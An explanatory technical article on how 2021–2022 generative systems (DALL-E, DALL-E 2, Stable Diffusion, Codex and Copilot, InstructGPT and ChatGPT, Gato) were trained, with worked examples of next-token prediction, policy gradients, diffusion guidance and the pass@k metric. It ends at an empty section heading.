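# Large generative models and reinforcement learning: Gato, image generators, Copilot and text assistants trained on human feedback

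## Generative models, reinforcement learning and the systems of 2021 and 2022

A generative model is a machine learning system that learns the distribution of its training data (which patterns occur, and how often) and then produces new samples from it. In 2021 and 2022, a few such models, much larger than most of their predecessors, began to do tasks that had each required a separate system. DALL-E, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion generated images from written descriptions. Codex wrote code, and the software company GitHub built its programming assistant Copilot on it. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed written instructions. Gato used a single network to play video games, caption photographs and stack blocks with a robot arm.

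People often discuss these systems together with reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for them and shifts towards the actions that score well. The connection is different for each system. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its text assistants. DeepMind trained Gato to imitate recordings of other agents, many of which had learned by reinforcement. Codex and the first image generators learned from examples alone. Developers have since used rewards to train coding models, image generators and robots too, and researchers still argue about how much a reward adds to what a model has already learned by imitation.

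### Predicting the next token

A spam filter attaches a label to an email. A generative model could write the email. To do that it needs a probability for every possible piece of data $x$, written $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training looks for the parameters that make the real examples as probable as possible. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, writes the objective as

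$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{x \in \text{dataset}} \log p_\theta(x).$$

The logarithm is a convenience: it turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum and leaves the best $\theta$ where it was.

A whole document is too large to score in one go, so developers cut it into tokens. A token, in the definition of OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), is any symbol from a discrete vocabulary; for a reader of English, each letter is a token from a vocabulary of 26. Language models mostly use pieces of words. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, which gives

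$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Training on this sum means repeatedly predicting the next token. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.2. That position contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61, to the sum. If a change in the parameters raises the probability to 0.4, the contribution rises to about −0.92. For every parameter, the training algorithm computes which direction of change would raise the sum and takes a small step that way, repeating this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies the right answer at each position. Researchers call this stage pretraining when it comes first and uses a broad collection of data.

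GPT-3, Codex, Gato and the first DALL-E all use a transformer to compute token probabilities. Its layers let each position in a sequence draw on information from earlier positions, with weights computed from the content. A mask hides later positions, so the model can train on every position in a sequence at once without access to the tokens it has to predict. To generate output, the model samples one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

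This procedure also works for images. For DALL-E, OpenAI turned each caption into at most 256 tokens and each image into 1,024, joined them into one stream and trained a transformer to predict the stream token by token. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion instead use diffusion, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, but they also learn from examples that people have collected.

The training objective does not measure whether text is true or useful, or whether code works. Predicting a false sentence improves the model's score as much as predicting a true one that is equally common on the web.

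### Prompting and supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a pretrained model is to write the beginning of a text, called a prompt, whose natural continuation is the desired output. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020, made the technique popular. In an example from OpenAI, the prompt contains the phrase "a person walking his dog in the park" and a statement that a French translation follows, and GPT-3 continues with "un homme qui promène son chien dans le parc". A user can also put a few worked examples before the question, which researchers call a few-shot prompt. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

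Continuing a text is different from answering a person. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it is matching the pattern of some random web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely", and pretraining optimizes only for prediction.

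The direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model, called the base model, further to reproduce outputs that someone has chosen. They keep the same log-likelihood objective and change only the data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write good replies to about 13,000 training prompts, then trained GPT-3 to produce similar replies.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) also describes Codex as fine-tuned, but its main training step was closer to a second round of pretraining on narrower data. The researchers continued GPT's next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. They filtered out files that looked machine-generated or malformed, but did not judge whether the remaining programs were good. They then trained a variant, Codex-S, on correct standalone functions,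 which is fine-tuning in the stricter sense.

### Learning from a reward

A small example with invented numbers covers most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. In this example, a model continues the earlier Moon-landing request in one of three ways. With probability 0.5 it adds more requests of the same sort, as if the page were a list of essay questions. With probability 0.3 it gives a short, plain answer, and with probability 0.2 it lectures on gravity. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, and here an action is a whole continuation. Someone then gives the plain answer a reward of 1 and the other continuations a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.3.

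The basic update, which researchers call a policy gradient, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$ (the prompt), $r$ is the reward for that action, $b$ is the baseline that the reward is compared with and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a$ more probable. With the average reward as the baseline, the plain answer has a weight of +0.7, so the update makes it more probable. The other two continuations each have a weight of −0.3, so the update makes them less probable.

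Suppose the model has an adjustable score for each of the three continuations and computes their probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. One step with $\alpha = 1$, averaged over many samples, changes each score by its continuation's probability times its weight: −0.15 for the list of requests, +0.21 for the plain answer and −0.06 for the lecture. The probabilities move from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19, and the average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.37. After many more such steps, the model would give the plain answer almost every time. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, builds on this idea and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

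The gradient in the formula is the same one that next-token training follows. Imitation is the special case in which every recorded action gets a weight of 1 and the actions come from a dataset instead of from the model's own attempts. If half of all such lines on the web appear in lists of essay questions, a model that learns perfectly from the web will continue with another question half the time, and training a model longer on the same data will only bring its output closer to that frequency. A reward can pull the model away from the frequencies in its data, but someone has to provide the reward, and the model improves only at whatever the reward measures.

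A model that learns by imitation is limited to what its data show, but it can combine those elements in new ways. OpenAI reported that DALL-E could merge unrelated concepts into objects that are unlikely to exist anywhere. Imitation gives the model no signal that one output is better than another, unless people supply one by choosing the data. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the paper on Gato, reports that DeepMind did this by keeping only recorded episodes that reached at least 80% of an expert's score. Even so, the specialised agents that produced Gato's Atari recordings, which had learned by reinforcement, played those games better than Gato did.

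Human demonstrations pose a subtler problem for text models. OpenAI (2022) pointed out when it announced ChatGPT that the ideal answer to a question depends on what the model has learned, while a demonstration reflects what its human author knows. If a trainer confidently writes down an obscure date, a model that has never stored that date learns to state dates confidently. A model scored on its own answers can in principle learn when to withhold an answer, but only if true answers score higher than false ones. OpenAI conceded that its reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" at the time.

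Another limit of reinforcement is that it can strengthen only actions that the model takes. If the plain answer had started with a probability of one in a billion, the model would hardly ever have produced it, so training would rarely have reinforced it. This limit is less absolute in a large network than in a toy with three scores, because the outputs share parameters and a change that favours one answer also favours similar ones. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training as mostly bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This argument rests on the size of the training run, so it may not hold where developers use far more computation and data in the reward stage.

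### From DALL-E to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced DALL-E on 5 January 2021. That month, with much less publicity, it also gave outside programmers access to an early InstructGPT trained only on written demonstrations. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) opened a limited preview of Copilot, which ran on Codex and suggested lines or whole functions as a programmer typed. Chen and colleagues published the Codex paper in July. Copilot used a separate version of Codex that OpenAI had prepared for production.

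On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its service for programmers. In April OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, published a paper on a text assistant it had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. DeepMind presented Gato on 12 May. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November (*Introducing ChatGPT*, 2022). It combined a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series with InstructGPT's methods and a free chat window.

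In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI alternated between releasing systems trained by imitation and systems trained with rewards, so even one company's release order does not show how each system learned.

### Where reinforcement learning entered

Surveys from the following months grouped these systems together. Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán (2023), in *ChatGPT is not all you need*, sorted the new models by input and output, with categories including text to image, text to code and text to text. They placed ChatGPT, Codex, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in these categories and listed Gato among the models that fit none. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) likewise lists ChatGPT, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Codex as examples of one technology. This grouping is sensible for readers who want to know what the systems are good for.

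Grouping these systems together leads to mistakes when a fact about one is applied to all. *ChatGPT is all you need to decolonize sub-Saharan Vocational Education* (2023) describes generative AI in general as the product of reinforcement learning from human feedback and gives DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as examples, although neither was trained that way. The same passage says generative AI answers follow-up questions and challenges incorrect premises, which is how OpenAI had described ChatGPT.

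The four kinds of system are often grouped together although their training differed, as follows.

| Kind of system | What its original training consisted of | Where reinforcement learning entered |
|---|---|---|
| Text assistants (InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, ChatGPT) | Next-token pretraining, then training on a reward that a second network had learned from people's choices between outputs | In the objective |
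| Gato | Next-token prediction on text, images and recorded episodes of play and robot control | In the data only: agents trained by reinforcement produced many of the recordings |
| Codex and the first Copilot | Next-token prediction on text, then on public code | Not at first |
| Image generators (DALL-E, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion) | Next-token prediction (DALL-E) or diffusion (the other two) on images with captions | Not at first |

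The row for text assistants simplifies how the products were trained. OpenAI said in a footnote to its January 2022 announcement that it had used a "slightly different training method" for the InstructGPT models on sale than for the ones in the paper. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives more detail on two later models. OpenAI made davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on highly scored samples from its own models, and only davinci-003 was trained with PPO against a learned reward. A customer who paid for an instruction-following model in 2022 may therefore have been using one trained without any reinforcement learning algorithm, though human judgement still shaped it. In the update formula, copying only the best-rated samples gives them a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, so the model learns from what people liked but is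 not directly pushed away from what they disliked.

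## How DALL-E, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion turn text into pictures

The first DALL-E generated pictures by predicting tokens, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion used diffusion. With both methods, developers had to handle the large number of values in a picture and make the picture match its caption.

### Pictures as tokens

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel. Predicting them one at a time would have taken far too much memory. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) also noted in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the paper on the first DALL-E, that a model trained on raw pixels uses much of its capacity on fine detail, leaving less for the larger shapes that make an object recognisable. They therefore trained DALL-E in two stages.

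The first stage produced a compressor called a discrete variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 possible codes, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. The grid's 1,024 codes are DALL-E's image tokens. This sequence is 192 times shorter than the list of raw pixel values, but the reconstructions sometimes lose the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shop front.

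In the second stage, the researchers trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. Errors on the image tokens made up seven eighths of the training loss because the goal was to generate pictures, not captions. To produce a picture, the transformer samples image tokens after the caption, and the decoder turns them into pixels.

The researchers also selected which pictures to show in the paper. For each caption, they generated 512 candidates and ranked them with CLIP, a separate OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training it on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. The score is the dot product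 of the two lists, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, a batch with captioned pictures of a dog, a bridge and a cake has nine possible pairs of picture and caption. Training raises the scores of the three correct pairs and lowers those of the other six.

Measured quality rose with the number of candidate images up to about 32, and only slowly after that. As in reinforcement learning, a score was used to select outputs, but it never changed DALL-E's parameters.

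Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare pictures from DALL-E and an earlier system, DF-GAN, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. DALL-E had not trained on those captions, but in best-of-five votes people chose its picture as more realistic 90.0% of the time and as the better match to the caption 93.3% of the time. DALL-E did much worse on a specialised collection of bird photographs, where it trailed the best earlier system by nearly 40 points on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better.

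### Pictures from noise

Diffusion begins with a process that needs no learning: adding noise to a real picture until nothing of it is visible. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and a formula that gives the result after any number of them directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

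Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately from a normal distribution for every value in the picture. The developers fix $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance so that it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the schedule in the paper, the original picture has a weight of about 0.006 at the last step.

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to work out which noise went in. Each training step takes a real picture, picks $t$ at random, mixes in fresh noise and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction:

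$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right].$$

If a pixel has a value of 0.5, the noise draw is −1 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, then the weights on the pixel and the noise are 0.8 and 0.6, and the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. A network that predicts the noise as −0.9 has a squared error of 0.01. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$ with that prediction gives an estimate of 0.425 for the original value of 0.5.

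To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise, until it reaches the last step. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because when almost nothing of a picture is visible, the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average over all the pictures that could be underneath. Each small step narrows the possibilities for the next one.

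This loss is related to the log-likelihood that language models maximize. Diffusion models can be trained on a bound on the log-likelihood that weights errors differently at different noise levels. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, so training focused less on nearly clean pictures and more on noisier ones. On a standard set of small pictures, the full bound gave slightly better likelihoods, but the simplified loss gave far better pictures, with an FID of 3.17 against 13.51.

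### The guidance scale

A diffusion model can draw on request if the caption is an extra input to the network. In practice developers also exaggerate the caption's influence, a technique called guidance. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, which describes OpenAI's text-to-image model between DALL-E and DALL-E 2, write it as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big],$$

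where $c$ is the caption, $\varnothing$ is an empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.2 for some value without the caption and 0.5 with it. At $s = 1$ the sampler uses 0.5, the ordinary prediction, and at $s = 3$ it uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. A higher scale pushes the picture towards whatever the caption makes more probable and away from what the network would have drawn anyway.

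Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. An earlier technique steered the sampler with a separate image classifier, following the direction that made the classifier more confident of the desired label. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture to fool a classifier, so a better score might mean only that the classifier had been fooled. Their version needs no classifier. Developers blank out the label or caption in some training examples, so one network learns to predict with and without it. OpenAI did this with 20% of captions for GLIDE.

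Guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. Nichol and colleagues also tried guiding the model with CLIP scores, but people preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance for both realism and fit to the caption. Judges chose GLIDE with classifier-free guidance over DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% of the time for matching the caption. OpenAI trained both models on the same dataset with roughly equal computation, so the improvement came mostly from the change of method.

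### DALL-E 2: a prior and a decoder

DALL-E 2 puts CLIP inside the generator. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the work between two models. A prior takes a caption $y$ and produces a CLIP image embedding $z$, a plausible summary of a picture with that caption. A decoder then draws a picture $x$ from the embedding and, optionally, the caption. In probabilities,

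$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y).$$

The researchers built two versions of the prior. One converts the embedding into discrete codes and predicts them in sequence, as DALL-E does. The other uses diffusion on the embedding itself, and it gave better results with less training computation. The decoder, a modified GLIDE with 3.5 billion parameters, produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

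The prior helps because CLIP's embedding of a caption differs from its embedding of a picture, and a caption leaves out many details that a picture has to include. A small version of the decoder had an FID of 16.55 when given text embeddings in place of image embeddings, against 7.99 with a prior. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start came much closer, at 9.16. People preferred the version with a prior to that decoder 57.0% of the time for photorealism and 53.1% for caption match, both with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the advantage in caption match is barely distinguishable from chance.

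The main human evaluation compared the full system with GLIDE. For photorealism, judges saw two pictures and chose the more realistic one. For caption match, they also saw the caption and chose the picture that fitted it better. For diversity, they compared two grids of 16 pictures from the same caption and chose the more varied grid. They could also answer "Not sure". The captions came from MS-COCO. The margins are 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 comparisons.

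| How often people preferred DALL-E 2's method to GLIDE | Photorealism | Caption match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the diffusion prior | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 70.5% ± 2.8 |
| With the token-predicting prior | 47.1% ± 3.1 | 41.1% ± 3.0 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |

With its better prior, DALL-E 2 produced pictures that were about as realistic as GLIDE's, matched the caption somewhat less well and were much more varied. Guidance accounts for much of the difference in variety. As OpenAI raised GLIDE's guidance scale, GLIDE's pictures converged on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior fixes the content of each picture in an embedding before guidance acts on the decoder, so different embeddings still lead to different pictures. These results apply to the research model, whereas OpenAI trained the public version for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for safety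 and visual appeal.

Before the human comparisons used to evaluate DALL-E 2, the researchers chose sampling settings using a small model that predicted which pictures people would prefer. They had trained it on 15,000 earlier human choices between pairs of pictures. OpenAI was already using similar learned scores as rewards for its text assistants, but the DALL-E 2 researchers used the score only to select settings, not to train the image generator.

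### Stable Diffusion: noise in a compressed space

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed the method behind Stable Diffusion to reduce the computation that diffusion models need. They reported that training the strongest diffusion models on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on a single newer A100. Much of this computation goes into details that people can hardly see, because the network has to process every pixel at every step.

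Their solution, like DALL-E's, was to compress the picture first. An autoencoder turns it into a smaller grid, called a latent representation, that keeps what people notice. Noising and denoising both happen on this grid, with the same squared-error loss as before, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the finished grid into pixels in a single pass. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with 1/64 as many positions to process at each step. A transformer encodes the caption, and the denoising network uses that encoding at several layers through attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it.

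To find out how much compression helps, Rombach and colleagues trained models with shrinking factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, keeping the number of parameters and training steps the same. After two million steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the uncompressed model's. At a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much. Factors between 4 and 16 worked well.

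Their text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned pictures. Guidance at a scale of 1.5 improved its FID on MS-COCO from 23.31 to 12.63. GLIDE scored 12.24 with about four times as many parameters, by the researchers' count. This efficiency helps explain why people could run Stable Diffusion on a graphics card at home. The method is less suitable where individual pixels matter, because the decoder cannot restore detail that the autoencoder has discarded.

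### Many tasks from one model

Earlier systems had to be trained specifically to turn a photograph into a sketch or change its style. DALL-E could do some of this from a caption. When Ramesh and colleagues gave it the top half of an image, which showed a cat, and asked for "the exact same cat" as a sketch below, it could sketch a similar cat. It could also recolour an animal or put it on a postage stamp, though not reliably. GLIDE produced pixel art and imitated the styles of particular artists.

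DALL-E also combined things that rarely occur together. When prompted for a tapir made of accordion, it drew a tapir with an accordion for a body, or an accordion with a keyboard shaped like a tapir's trunk.

DALL-E 2's embeddings made other edits possible. The system can make a variation of a picture by encoding it with CLIP and decoding the embedding with some randomness, which keeps the subject and style but changes incidental details. Mixing the embeddings of two pictures gives a blend of both. Users can also edit a picture with words. To turn an adult lion into a cub, the system subtracts the text embedding of "a photo of an adult lion" from that of "a photo of lion cub", moves the picture's embedding part of the way in that direction and decodes the result. The same procedure turned a winter landscape into an autumn one and a Victorian house into a modern one.

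OpenAI's GLIDE needed extra training to replace part of a picture, a task called inpainting. Nichol and colleagues first tried it with the ordinary model, but the results sometimes had visible seams because the model had access only to a noisy version of the surroundings. They then fine-tuned GLIDE on pictures with random regions erased, after which it could add a vase of flowers to a table with matching light and shadows.

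### Colours, letters, numbers and relations

The generators were much better at drawing the things a caption mentions than at combining them as it describes. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, DALL-E sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog.

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at matching colours to objects. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it often mixed up which cube had which colour. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding was the cause. They had some evidence, since the system still swapped objects' colours when they encoded a real picture and decoded it again without the prior. CLIP's training probably explains this. CLIP learns to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch, and it can usually do so by detecting that the picture contains a red cube and a blue cube. The arrangement matters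 only if the batch also includes a caption with the colours reversed, which is rare.

DALL-E 2 also failed at spelling. When asked for a sign reading "deep learning", it drew signs with garbled letters. The researchers again thought the embedding might not record spelling precisely. They also blamed tokenization, because the model receives words as chunks rather than letters and has to learn how each chunk looks from pictures containing it.

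There was less evidence on counting. Informal tests by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson found problems with numbers and negation. Google included prompts that test counting in DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts it used to compare Imagen, its 2022 text-to-image diffusion model, with DALL-E 2, GLIDE and latent diffusion.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) systematically tested how well DALL-E 2 depicts relations between objects. They chose 15 relations from research on human perception and development. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they made five prompts by drawing at random from six objects and six agents, with some restrictions (only a box or a bowl could have something in it). They took the first 18 pictures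 DALL-E 2 returned for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants saw the pictures for ten prompts and selected every picture that matched the prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures. The rate was 28.4% for relations with an agent and 16.9% for physical ones. Only "touching", "helping" and "kicking" scored significantly above 25%, and no relation scored significantly above 50%. Conwell and Ullman thought participants might have interpreted "helping" generously, since a picture of one robot touching another could pass for help.

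Participants accepted an average of 42% of the pictures for "touching", but they accepted 87% of those for a child touching a bowl and only 11% of those for a monkey touching an iguana. Similarly, DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but failed to draw a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that the successes came from familiar scenes in the training data, not from an understanding of the relation.

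The evidence fits that reading, but the test is harsh. Random pairing produces many scenes that hardly anyone has photographed, and the study did not test how often people would accept a human artist's competent drawing of a monkey touching an iguana. The 87% for the child and the bowl does show that participants were willing to accept good pictures. Whatever the explanation, a user who wanted an unusual arrangement in 2022 would usually have had to try many times.

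CLIP's scores only moderately matched people's judgments of whether DALL-E 2 had got a relation right. The correlation between CLIP's average score for a prompt and participants' average acceptance was 0.39. Writing in a picture could also mislead CLIP badly. In an example from the DALL-E 2 paper, CLIP gave a 99.98% probability that an apple labelled "iPod" was an iPod. Sampling many pictures and keeping the one with the highest CLIP score, as OpenAI did for DALL-E, is therefore a weak way to correct errors in how objects are arranged.

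### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Both routes are still in use. In his 2026 history of the field, Shirvani describes a general move from diffusion on pixels to diffusion in a compressed space, which Stable Diffusion made popular. Newer models often replace the noising process with flow matching, which learns a more direct path from noise to picture and needs fewer steps.

Token prediction returned with multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one system. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, as the first DALL-E did. Shirvani lists stable training and flexible conditioning among the strengths of this approach, and slow generation at high resolution as its main weakness.

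The trade-off between fidelity and variety has persisted since the early models. *Generative Models*, an overview from August 2026, still describes stronger guidance as improving the match to the prompt but reducing diversity. The match rates from 2022 don't show how well current systems perform, but counting, colour binding and the position of objects are still standard test items, and developers have since trained generators with rewards for getting them right.

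## How Codex and GitHub Copilot write code

A computer can check a program by running it, whereas people have to judge whether a picture fits its caption. OpenAI ran Codex's programs to measure how often they were correct, but it trained Codex without reinforcement learning, so the results were not used as a reward.

### Training on public code

In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, then filtered them down to 159 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues used this data to continue training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters to predict the next token, using 100 billion tokens of code. For the largest model, this additional training took about as much computation as the original training.

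Models that started from GPT learned faster than models trained on code from scratch, but ended up no better. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the first round of training, mostly on English, to help because programmers describe what they want in English. They suspected that the code dataset was large enough to make the earlier training unnecessary. Python marks its structure with indentation, which GPT-3's vocabulary encoded inefficiently, so the researchers added tokens for runs of spaces and could then represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

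Next-token prediction can produce code on request because many Python functions begin with a docstring, a short description in plain words, followed by the code. When a docstring asked for a list "with elements incremented by 1", Codex wrote a likely continuation, a line that adds 1 to each element. Describing existing code was harder to prompt because descriptions rarely come after the code, so the researchers trained a separate model, Codex-D, on examples with the code first. Some of its docstrings, such as "I just found this function online", show how literally these models imitate their data.

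The paper's measurements apply to research models. Copilot ran on a descendant of them, and OpenAI did not publish the same tests for it.

### HumanEval and pass@k

To test Codex, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each problem has a function name with its inputs, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which check the function's output on particular inputs. The researchers wrote new problems because the training data probably contained solutions to published ones. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

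Earlier studies often scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. This method can mislead, because two correct programs can look quite different and a single wrong character can make a program incorrect. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, a common measure of text similarity, for Codex's programs and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

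Their own measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples for a problem passes all its tests. Generating $k$ samples and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy estimate. The researchers instead generated a larger number $n$ (200 per problem), counted the $c$ samples that passed and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

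The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ samples that contain only failures. With five samples, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, there are ten possible pairs. Six contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40.

A simpler formula takes the observed success rate of 1/5 and computes 1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36, but its estimates are too low on average. For example, if a model is right half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. When it generates two samples, neither is correct 25% of the time, one is correct 50% of the time, and both are correct 25% of the time. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The researchers' formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75.

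The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single sample, while GPT models of the same size without the extra training on code solved almost none. Training data mattered more than size. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters solved 13.2%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included some code.

With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table.

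Codex-S, the variant with additional training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the benchmark problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100. The researchers collected about 10,000 of its training problems from contest and interview sites and about 40,000 from functions that ran during the automated tests of open-source projects. They had Codex attempt each training problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved, because they considered these either ambiguous or too hard. The test results therefore helped choose the problems, but Codex-S learned to copy the reference solutions rather than its own successful attempts.

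### The effect of repeated sampling

The paper shows three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of being correct. With one sample for each, Codex would solve 36% of these problems on average. With 100 samples for each, it would almost certainly solve the first two, and its chance on the third would rise to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%, bringing the average to 80%. Repeated sampling adds little on problems that Codex already solves reliably, so most of the gain comes from problems it solves once in ten or once in a few hundred attempts.

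Codex failed much more often on some problems than on others. With ten samples per problem, it solved 46.8% of them, but it would have solved about 97% if each sample had had a 28.8% chance of being correct on every problem. On many problems, correct programs were so rare that ten attempts were not enough.

The samples also have to differ from each other. Developers control this with the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for generating one sample and 0.8 for generating 100. The higher temperature makes the average sample worse, but under pass@100 a problem counts as solved if at least one of the 100 samples works.

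A programmer who wants a suggestion while typing usually has no tests to pick out the correct sample. To choose without tests, Chen and colleagues averaged the model's log-probabilities for the tokens in each sample and picked the sample with the highest average. With this method, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% when they used tests to choose. Using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could be slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because every extra token lowers the sum, which penalizes longer programs.

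Filtering samples with even a few tests helped much more. On APPS, a harder collection of contest problems, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one sample. With 1,000 samples, at least one was correct for 25.0% of the problems. Each problem statement included three example inputs and outputs, and when the researchers submitted a sample that passed all three, Codex solved 22.8%. On competition-level problems, the corresponding figures were 0.02%, 3.2% and 3.0%.

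In 2021, there were many programming problems that Codex usually got wrong but sometimes solved, and a quick automatic check could identify the correct programs. Developers later used such checks as rewards to train models to produce correct programs more often.

### Long instructions, variables and buggy prompts

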